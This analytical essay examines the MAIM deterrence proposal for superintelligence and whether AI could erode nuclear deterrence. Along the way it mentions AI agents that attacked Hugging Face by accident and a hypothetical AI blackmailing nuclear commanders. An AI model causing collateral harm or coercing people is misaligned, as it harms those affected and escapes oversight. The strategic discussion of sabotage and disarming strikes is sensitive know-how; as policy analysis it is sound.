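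Both dangers are greatest in an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think a state that let such a process run at full speed would probably lose control of it, and that some states might take the risk anyway. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials who feared losing an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above 10 per cent. Because their rivals would have no say in that gamble, there is good reason to expect those rivals to interfere.

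Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the "default" because they think states already have the means to act on this motive. Frontier AI needs very large data centres, which are hard to hide, and chips from a fragile supply chain. Few AI companies could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, push the cost of the whole project into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and still be open to spies. A state should therefore expect a bid for dominance to fail, which may deter it from starting one.

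The proposal is less clear about whether states already live under this regime. The paper's abstract says that MAIM describes the present situation, while TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that it will become the default as nations recognize the possibility. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, could not tell whether the paper was predicting MAIM or recommending it. The difference matters because a threat cannot deter a rival that has not noticed it.

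The threatened response is an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on AI facilities to wider hostilities, which might have nothing to do with AI. Starting low gives the target a chance to back down and lets the threatening state find out whether a milder action is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

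*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the standoff needs careful management to stay peaceful. It recommends that states explain the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities and keeping advanced chips away from regimes and groups that threats might not deter. Inspections would help states tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary consumer service. States would also agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept the superpowers from shielding their cities. The standoff is meant to give states some years in which agreed inspections and jointly held off-switches could gradually replace spying and sabotage.

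### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

MAIM and mutual assured destruction (MAD) have similar names but rely on different threats. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act before the danger has matured, even if its rival has attacked nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja describe this as pre-emption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It is often closer to prevention, since the danger may still be months or years away.

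| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the response** | A nuclear attack | A project that could bring dominance or escape control |
| **What the response does** | Devastates the attacker | Delays or disables the project |
| **What must survive** | Each side's retaliatory weapons | Each side's means of sabotage |
| **What must stay exposed** | Each side's population | Each side's AI projects |
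| **Kind of deterrence** | Punishment | Mostly denial, with punishment on the top rung |

Tan uses a simple formula to show how much retaliation does for nuclear deterrence. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

where *π* is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can use them, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, a prize of about 122 is enough to justify it. If the rival's weapons are well protected and the chance falls to 10 per cent, the prize has to exceed 9,100.

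In Tan's account of the race to AGI, the state that falls behind cannot retaliate. MAIM can be seen as an attempt to give that state a way to lower the leader's chance of success.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks the analogy with MAD is backwards. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War superpowers avoided war because neither could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI and does not need MAD's assumptions. That is a fair reply, but if MAIM works by a different mechanism, the long nuclear peace is not evidence that it will work.

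### Recognising a bid for dominance

A state can sensibly carry out the threat only if it can tell when a rival is bidding for dominance. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that it can.

- **Misleading indicators.** Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because its developers had achieved so much with comparatively little hardware.
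- **Speed.** A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts understood what had happened.
- **Dispersal.** Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models in the United States alone, some of them with several sites.
- **Espionage that escalates.** A spy who copies a rival's research to judge how dangerous it is has also stolen it. The rival may see this as an attempt to win the race, not to police it.

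Arnold thinks China can infiltrate American laboratories more easily than the United States can infiltrate Chinese ones, because American laboratories have poor security. American analysts can, however, study the models that Chinese companies publish. If he is right, MAIM would restrain the United States more reliably than China.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if bids for dominance are rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of large AI projects are such bids, and that an intelligence service flags 80 per cent of them but also 10 per cent of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 40 of the 50 bids and 95 of the 950 other projects. Only 40 of the 135 flagged projects, or about 30 per cent, would be real bids. For 90 per cent of flagged projects to be real bids, the service would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to just under 0.5 per cent without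 missing any more bids.

A frightened government might not wait for better evidence. If sabotage is certain to stop a real bid, then at these odds attacking a flagged project looks better than waiting whenever missing a real bid is more than about 2.4 times as bad as hitting a harmless project. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence will put the ratio far higher.

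False alarms also weaken deterrence. Schelling thought every threat needs a matching promise not to carry it out if the rival complies. A government that attacks harmless projects breaks that promise, and a state that expects sabotage whether or not it races has little reason to hold back.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to mistaken attacks, and rely on inspections to reduce the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a working threat to get the inspections. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but he expects other states to resist that as blackmail.

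Inspections offer a partial way out of the circle. In the illustration, the owners of the 95 harmless projects have a strong reason to admit inspectors, since that could save them from a mistaken attack. If most of them did, the other side would have more reason to suspect a project whose owner refused. But a state might also refuse because it had unrelated military or commercial secrets in the same building. Inspections could make detection good enough for deterrence, but fear of a mistaken attack may not be enough to persuade states to admit inspectors.

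### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at the use of thousands of AIs to do fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is almost the last point at which a state could react. A company that already has thousands of AIs writing software could switch them to improving AI, and if recursive self-improvement moved quickly, its government might gain a decisive advantage before anyone abroad could respond.

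A rival could also approach this line without clearly crossing it. If AIs did 60 per cent of a laboratory's research one year, 75 per cent the next and 90 per cent the year after, no single increase would seem to justify risking a war. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Abecassis expects it because AI's contribution to research grows gradually.

Moving the line to an earlier stage would mean restricting AI progress in general, but Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to keep the benefits of ordinary AI development. A company that trains a model to be better at programming will probably make it better at AI research too, whether or not it meant to. Developers also cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to extend a model's abilities after its main training is over.

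Scientists from several countries proposed a similar line in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that what counts as meaningful approval is still unclear. For example, an engineer who approves a thousand AI-written changes a day without reading them might satisfy the rule's wording but not its purpose.

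Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Much of the law also relies on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that a line drawn at "AGI" would be too vague to work.

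The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. Rivals may have left the grid alone for reasons other than deterrence, and a national blackout would be obvious to everyone. Abecassis uses Taiwan as an example, but an invasion would also be easy to recognise, even though the United States leaves it unclear whether it would fight for the island. In both cases only the response is ambiguous. With an intelligence recursion, the trigger would be ambiguous too, because it could begin inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a red line need not be exact, but it does have to mark something that other states can see.

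Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to monitor than a change in how a laboratory does its research. But a line there would prevent or delay many of the benefits of AI as well as its dangers.

### Whether sabotage would work and last

A nuclear weapon reliably destroys its target, but nobody knows how well sabotage would work against a major AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training to another one. Abecassis adds that developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. He compares such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Although Stuxnet is famous as a success, it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could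 have affected.

Abecassis has also seen this in tabletop exercises, in which participants play rival governments. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides down, but he had yet to see an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. These exercises are weak evidence because the results depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage, and he acknowledges that the sample is small.

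If sabotage only delays a project, a state would have to keep repeating it to hold a rival back. Suppose a project needs two more years and each attack sets it back three months. One attack a year would extend the two years to about two and a half. To stop the project altogether, the state would have to attack every three months, and each attack would have to work as well as the last, even though the rival would be learning from them.

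But MAIM may work even if sabotage only delays a rival. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, not from how good the rival's AI is. On that view, stealing a model is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. If the leader is seven months ahead, setting it back by seven months removes the lead. This works for a state that is close behind and still making progress, but it does much less for a country such as Russia, which has little prospect of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country in that position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

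A threat of retaliation can also protect an AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hatz describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This proposal would use deterrence to keep AI projects safe, whereas MAIM needs them to stay vulnerable.

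According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these objections apply the standards of retaliation to MAIM. They argue that MAIM does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever carries it out. They also expect norms to change, so that governments see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence.

Their point about attribution holds for the simplest kind of denial, in which a state gives up because it expects its project to fail. But they also want early sabotage to show rivals that they have crossed a line. A victim that thinks the damage was an accident won't learn where the line is, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it. MAIM can therefore slow a project without attribution, but it needs attribution for sabotage to work as a warning.

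The larger problem is that the actions states are most likely to take are the least likely to stop a project. Espionage and covert sabotage are believable threats because states already use them against each other, but they might only cause delays. Physical attacks on a nuclear power's data centres could do more damage, but it is hard to believe that a government would order them on uncertain evidence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made a related objection in an earlier RAND essay, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Mazarr summarises it, there would be hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither country could hit them all without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that a state needs to disable only the dangerous project. That may be true, but the state would first have to identify that project correctly.

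### Whether the threat outweighs the prize

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, even if the sabotage would be effective. A state would end up without its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was sabotaged, so it would have little to lose by continuing. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they describe the consequence of a successful MAIM attack as "loss of the program".

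Applying Tan's formula for a nuclear first strike to a bid for superintelligence gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose sabotage cuts the bid's chance of success to 10 per cent and the attempt again costs 10. A failed nuclear strike brought a penalty of 1,000 from retaliation, but a sabotaged AI project brings no further penalty, so *D* is zero. The bid is then worth making for any prize above 100, compared with 9,100 in the nuclear case. Sabotage alone would have to cut the chance of success to about one in 900 to deter as strongly as secure nuclear weapons did in that example.

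There are two ways to strengthen the deterrent. The first is to also threaten punishment, meaning attacks on targets other than the AI project. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to do this, because delay alone is unlikely to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears being dominated. It would also make MAIM more dangerous, since threats of punishment tend to escalate more than threats of denial. The second way is to rely on leaders' dislike of gambling. A government might refuse to spend heavily on a project that would probably fail, even if the potential gain justified the risk on paper. Abecassis thinks this helps the case for MAIM, but fear of a rival could make the same leaders more willing to gamble.

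Mazarr describes another incentive to race. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack altogether, so the threat of sabotage would give it a reason to hurry and hide its work.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. Threats aimed specifically at an intelligence recursion could push that state towards less dangerous methods. It would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused inspections and carried on through several rounds of sabotage, other governments would have much better evidence of its intentions. These benefits are real, but most of them come from slowing a race or understanding it better, and they do not show that the threat would prevent one.

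A better answer to Rehman and his colleagues is that a state might not have to give up its whole programme. If the red line covers only fully automated AI research, a state that respects it can still sell AI services, use AI in its factories and train new models. It would lose far more from sabotage than from respecting the line, so it has a reason to comply. But this defence depends on the late red line that Abecassis thinks is nearly impossible to police. His earlier line, at chips and computing power, would be easier to police, but a state that respected it would give up much more of its AI programme, and Rehman and his colleagues' objection would then apply almost in full. No one has yet shown that states would respect a red line early enough for their rivals to enforce.

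### Whether MAIM causes the danger or inherits it

Hendrycks and Khoja say that many complaints about MAIM are really about the race to superintelligence. Even if nobody had proposed MAIM, they argue, states would be unsure of each other's progress, afraid of a sudden breakthrough and tempted to attack early. MAIM would add a more structured way to handle those fears, through warnings, inspections and steps short of war.

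In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the dangers of any race in which states expect AGI to bring dominance. They think such a war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others. They oppose racing but leave room for "carefully crafted deterrence measures" alongside international cooperation, because threats and agreements could both influence whether an opponent races.

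But a policy can make an existing danger worse. Two governments that already fear each other could become more likely to attack if they announce that they will sabotage each other's projects, prepare to do it and leave their own projects exposed. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the source of the danger, but they still have to show that MAIM would reduce it.

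Two RAND proposals would instead make sabotage less useful. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, keep close enough to the other in AI to avoid panic, and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly call for a more resilient American AI industry and better ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that the United States could ride out the arrival of AGI whoever built it first. Their strategy does not try to win or slow the race.

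The two camps disagree about protecting data centres because they expect AI to develop differently. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that turning new abilities into power will often take years. If so, no single project can suddenly give its owner a lead that rivals can't close, and protecting AI projects removes the temptation to attack them. Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion, in which AI improves AI, could produce a sudden leap. If they are right, nobody could stop a well-protected project in time, and a rival that saw the protection going up might attack before it was finished.

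### What 2026 changed

By November 2026 AI was speeding up AI research, as Amodei has said and METR's estimate of Anthropic's faster progress suggests. This makes an intelligence recursion more plausible. It also supports Abecassis's expectation that automation would come gradually, with no obvious moment for a rival to object.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would give a rival a clearer moment to protest. If the rival could verify the wait, it would know when a new American model was due to start work on its successor, and would have two or three months to object. But the proposal is for American law and would not give China a way to verify it.

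The size of the current gap between American and Chinese models matters much less to the case for MAIM than whether a recursion could speed up progress tenfold, which nobody knows. The better measures suggest that Chinese models are only seven or eight months behind, which gives Wildeford and Delaney reason to doubt that either country could leap to dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the leader starts a recursion seven months before its rival and moves ten times as fast as before. By the time the rival starts, the leader has made 70 months of progress at the old pace and the rival seven, so the lead has grown from seven months to almost six years.

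Sabotage has probably become harder. The commenter who defended MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay was confident partly because security was terrible and there were few frontier data centres, and accepted that states would eventually have to deal with changes in either. Anthropic has since set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want better security to keep powerful models away from terrorists. Such security may stop terrorists without stopping a great power's intelligence services. But MAIM depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects, and the more successful the security is, the less they can see.

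OpenAI's agents partly illustrated the attribution problem when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Wildeford and Delaney had asked whom a state should punish if a swarm of AIs with no clear operator attacked it. The July attack did not become an international dispute because the agents belonged to an American company and attacked another company by accident. A similar attack on a Chinese laboratory could easily have been mistaken for American sabotage.

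There is no public evidence that the American or Chinese government has adopted MAIM, and Mazarr finds that neither seems to think in terms of it. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts, according to most reports, see no moment of great strategic danger approaching. This does not mean that either government has rejected MAIM, and secret plans could be quite different. Outside government, the debate remains unsettled. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues cited Hendrycks and his co-authors alongside Abecassis as holding "different views".

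### Which of its conditions hold

MAIM is right that a government would want to stop a rival it believed was about to gain permanent dominance or lose control of a superintelligence. The great powers can also spy on large AI projects today and probably slow them down, although better security could weaken that ability.

Two other conditions for deterrence are not met. States have not agreed on a red line that is both visible from abroad and early enough to act on. Milder sabotage also does too little damage to deter a state that thinks winning would bring world dominance, and more severe sabotage risks a war between nuclear powers. Precise and reliable inspections would help with the red line but would do less to fix the weak threat, because a state that expects its rival to win may prefer a poor chance of success to none.

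The largest unknown is how fast a recursion would move. MAIM fits best if a recursion is fast enough to frighten other states but slow enough for them to interrupt. One that took years would let rivals watch, argue and respond in stages, but would give them less reason to fear a sudden leap, while one that took weeks would leave them almost no time to respond. It is also unknown whether governments would believe the danger in time, or agree on what they were seeing. Until they do, MAIM is better understood as a warning about how states might react to a bid for superintelligence than as a deterrent that would prevent one.

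## Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

A state that falls behind in AI may have no way to retaliate with AI, but if it has nuclear weapons it can still destroy its rival's cities. That limits what even a very large AI lead could achieve, unless AI also takes away the weaker state's second-strike capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out that states have found it hard to fully impose their will on a nuclear-armed rival.

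Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter the worst attacks. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that nuclear deterrent too, leaving rivals at the state's mercy. It might come from a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could not hide, a way to locate every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stopped any retaliation.

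James Fearon argues against this in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND published. He thinks a state with well-prepared nuclear forces could defeat all of these threats, even without advanced AI of its own.

### What a disarming strike has to achieve

A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by AI Frontiers and the Foundation for American Innovation, lists three things such a strike must do at once. The attacker has to find and destroy the enemy's submarines, find and destroy its mobile launchers, and prevent launch on warning, in which the victim fires back as soon as its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. China and Russia have mobile launchers, but the United States,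 Britain and France do not. The article acknowledges that a fully successful strike is nearly impossible today.

Some illustrative arithmetic shows why. Suppose the attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher, and that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. The table gives the chance that at least one launcher survives:

| | 90% chance of destroying each | 99% chance | 99.9% chance |
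|---|---|---|---|
| **10 launchers** | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| **100 launchers** | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten launchers will probably miss at least one. Small arsenals are much more exposed than large ones, so AI could threaten North Korea's deterrent long before it threatened Russia's.

A breakthrough in tracking could change these odds by linking the launchers' fates. Suppose the attacker has a new tracking method with a 90 per cent chance of locating all ten launchers and a 10 per cent chance of locating none. The attacker still has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any particular launcher, and one launcher still survives on average. But the chance that at least one survives falls from 65 per cent to 10 per cent. The attacker also takes on a new risk, because the chance that all ten survive rises from one in ten billion to 10 per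 cent.

States have good reason to keep several kinds of nuclear force, because an attacker would have to find all of them. If submarines, mobile launchers and bombers each require a different tracking method, and each method has a 90 per cent chance of working, all three will work only about 73 per cent of the time. In the other 27 per cent of cases, at least one whole force will survive.

### Finding submarines

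To disarm a submarine fleet, an attacker must locate every boat on patrol at the same moment and track them all until its weapons arrive. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that AI could pick out faint traces of a submarine, such as slight changes in water temperature or its swirling wake. It also mentions neutrinos from missile exhausts, which is implausible because missiles burn chemical fuel and neutrinos come from nuclear reactions. AI can find a weak signal in a mass of data, but only if a sensor has recorded it. Sea water absorbs light and most radio waves, so recording such signals would take a vast number of sensors in the right places.

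Occasional sightings would not be enough either. One hour after a sighting, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square nautical miles. After ten hours, the area would be almost 7,900.

An attacker might instead follow submarines from places they have to pass. According to the Modern War Institute essay, Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of underwater drones to track American missile submarines through narrow passages. This would not require a transparent ocean, but the drones would have to keep up with the submarine and report back through water without its owner noticing. The owner could also send out its own drones to imitate a submarine's signature. Andrew Lim has suggested to Fearon that if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai,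 where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

A detection breakthrough could still come as a surprise. In the Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) include submarine detection among problems whose solutions are easy to check. A state could have AI agents try thousands of ideas and would need only one to work. Generous et al. estimate that a human team might spend a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking a code, while AI could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. The comparison is less convincing for submarines, because a detection method needs trials at sea, while a computer can check a codebreaking method in minutes.

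### Tracking mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines, and AI could help find them by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. But an attacker needs to know where a launcher will be when the warhead lands. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away. The attacker would have to keep watching the launcher and redirect the weapon in flight, or use enough warheads to cover the whole area.

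The defender can also hide launchers in tunnels and surround them with decoys. More decoys make sensor fusion, which combines many imperfect readings into one accurate picture, harder. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, including a quantum one. A problem that is unsolvable in general can still have easy cases, and a careless defender might present one. But deterrence doesn't require the problem to be unsolvable, only that the attacker can't be confident of finding everything.

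AI could help the defender as much as the attacker. Russia and Ukraine have both used decoys that copy the appearance, radar signature and heat of real equipment. According to the Modern War Institute essay, AI is likely to produce much better deceptions, including false images inserted into a satellite feed. The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that American forces use AI to exploit large numbers and deception. The study is about warfare in general, but these tactics would also protect mobile launchers.

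AI could also help protect the networks that control nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues, citing James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023), note that AI could strengthen cybersecurity as well as undermine it. A state that used AI to find weaknesses in its own networks before an adversary did would have a more survivable deterrent than it has now.

### Missile defence

The same arithmetic applies to a missile shield as to a disarming strike. If interceptors have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 incoming warheads gets through. If a first strike has left only ten warheads for retaliation, the chance falls to 10 per cent. The worry behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was that a shield could stop a retaliation weakened in this way.

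The worry has returned with Golden Dome, the large expansion of American air and missile defences that President Trump announced in January 2025. AI might help such a system tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors to the warheads. But nobody can rehearse a defence against a full nuclear attack, and Fearon thinks a perfect shield would be even harder to achieve than a perfect first strike.

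An opponent can also design weapons to evade the shield. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and so can fractional orbital systems, which carry a warhead part of the way around the Earth before bringing it down. Other weapons avoid the shield entirely, such as Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia developed partly in response to American missile defence. Fearon expects that a near-perfect shield would lead states to look for more ways around it, such as hiding weapons close to their targets in peacetime.

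These countermeasures support his claim that retaliation would remain possible, but some of them would make the world more dangerous. A weapon hidden near a city gives almost no warning, and someone else might find it or its owner might lose control of it.

### Interfering with command and control

An attacker that could stop launch orders from getting through might not need to find the weapons first. But it would have to block every route an order could take before the victim noticed and fired. According to the Modern War Institute essay, the American command system consists of more than 250 systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

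Fearon points out that the damage from a cyberattack would probably be temporary. To disarm its rival permanently, the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the rival's government, which brings back the problem of finding the weapons. He recommends isolating command systems more strictly from outside networks and combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Crews could also program missiles before launch so that the missiles need no further contact.

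He doesn't prove these measures would work against a very capable AI. He writes that he would "be surprised" if nobody could find a way to secure the communications, which is an informed guess. He also has no answer to an AI that could blackmail or brainwash the people in the chain of command, though he doubts nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems if such an AI existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) argues that technical upgrades alone will not secure the American system, which also needs better governance and more resilience.

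Hidden intrusions could make war less or more likely. Fearon thinks that leaders who suspect that rivals have penetrated their systems will be less confident in any complicated operation, including an attack. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders who do not suspect an intrusion might enter a confrontation unaware that their systems no longer work, and that both sides could then expect to win.

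### Whether countermeasures would keep up

Fearon argues more broadly that a disarming strike would consist of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could practise together. If a strike had 1,000 steps that all had to succeed, and each were 99.99 per cent reliable, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of success. If each were 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance would be about 37 per cent. An AI could simulate the attack many times, but without data from a real one it could not know which reliability figure was right. It also could not predict a truly random choice, such as a patrol route that a commander picked by tossing coins.

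The main problem with this argument is that remedies could take too long. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If a rival found and used a weakness in three years and the remedy took ten, the deterrent would be exposed for seven. Generous and colleagues are not sure that any change to existing forces would protect against weaknesses that AI found. They would prefer a wide variety of delivery methods, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, though they admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

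Delays would affect the attacker too. A design for a better submarine detector poses no threat until the attacker has built thousands of detectors and put them in the sea, which the defender may notice. The defender can also arrange decoys and dispersal much faster than it can build a new submarine. A cyberattack requires far less construction, so a sudden AI lead seems most likely to outpace the defence of command systems.

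Fearon's argument is stronger when arsenals are large and varied. Hendrycks and colleagues describe capabilities that AI "might" make possible, but a strategic monopoly over Russia or the United States would require several of them to work at once, on the first try. Fearon's argument is less clearly right for small arsenals, or for a superintelligence whose abilities nobody can yet describe. RAND has not settled the matter either. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) proposes a research agenda that includes the effects of AI on deterrence and crisis management.

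If Fearon is right, getting to AGI first is worth much less than many advocates of racing think. His example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet is very risky to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can hold out against the stronger one. An AI-driven economic boom would not change that, though it might help a state seize marginal territory that its nuclear-armed opponent cared less about.

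### Why fear matters even if it is mistaken

A state may act on the fear of losing its deterrent even if it never loses it. It could build more weapons, disperse them or adopt launch on warning. Each response protects its forces but may alarm its rivals.

China already shows some of this behaviour. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* puts the number of new silo launchers at 350 by the 2030s. CSIS finds from Chinese writings and deployments that China still consistently wants forces that can survive a disarming strike, though some experts suspect from the scale of the construction that it wants status or superiority. Fixed silos are a poor way to survive such a strike, but hundreds more of them would at least give an attacker many more targets to destroy.

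American policy gives China some grounds for concern. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that the United States keeps a role for counterforce strikes to limit the damage an enemy could do, along with the forces to carry them out. The Chinese build-up has in turn alarmed Washington. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the build-up and the war in Ukraine were two reasons why the United States and Russia failed to extend New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, before it expired in February 2026. This looks like a security dilemma that AI did not start, though fear of AI would make it worse.

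Dispersal hides weapons from an attacker, but a government that disperses them during a crisis may appear to be preparing for war. Launch on warning is riskier, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. If the policy carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of at least one over 30 years would be about 3 per cent, even if the AI breakthrough that the government feared never happened.

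Fearon doubts that many leaders would plan a first strike merely because their odds had improved. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified fears could make states quick to fire. But if AI-driven deception made the nuclear balance harder to assess, a potential attacker would also be less sure of success. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that American officials should tone down their talk of AI wonder weapons, because rivals may take it seriously.

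### Automating the decision to launch

Automation is another way to make sure retaliation follows an attack. The best-known example is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called the "dead hand", which Russia reportedly still maintains. If an attack cut off the leadership, this partly automated system would bypass the normal chain of command and give launch authority to lower levels. An enemy could then gain little by killing the leaders first. In principle, the leaders could also wait when a warning was uncertain, because retaliation would no longer depend on their survival.

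A "dead hand", a system that launches nuclear retaliation automatically, might act when no attack has happened. North Korea warned in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Some analysts in the United States also want an AI-enabled dead hand, to make American threats more credible.

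AI could shape a nuclear decision by sorting warnings from sensors or recommending targets, even if it doesn't launch weapons itself. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. A leader under pressure might choose from an algorithm's list of options without noticing that it left out a better one.

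AI could give a leader more or less time to decide whether to fire back. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 8 minutes to confirm the warning, and the order to fire back takes 7 minutes to carry out, which leaves the leader 15 minutes to decide. If AI cut the confirmation time to 1 minute, the leader would have 22. This would help if the military left the extra minutes to the leader, but it could instead use them to prepare a faster launch. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* likewise asks whether better decision support reduces the risk of nuclear war or only makes escalation faster and more opaque.

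### What nuclear states have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the association last reviewed in July 2026, lists commitments of some kind from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states:

| State | Commitment | What it covers |
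|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 2022 nuclear policy, reaffirmed in May 2026 | Informing, making and carrying out the president's decision |
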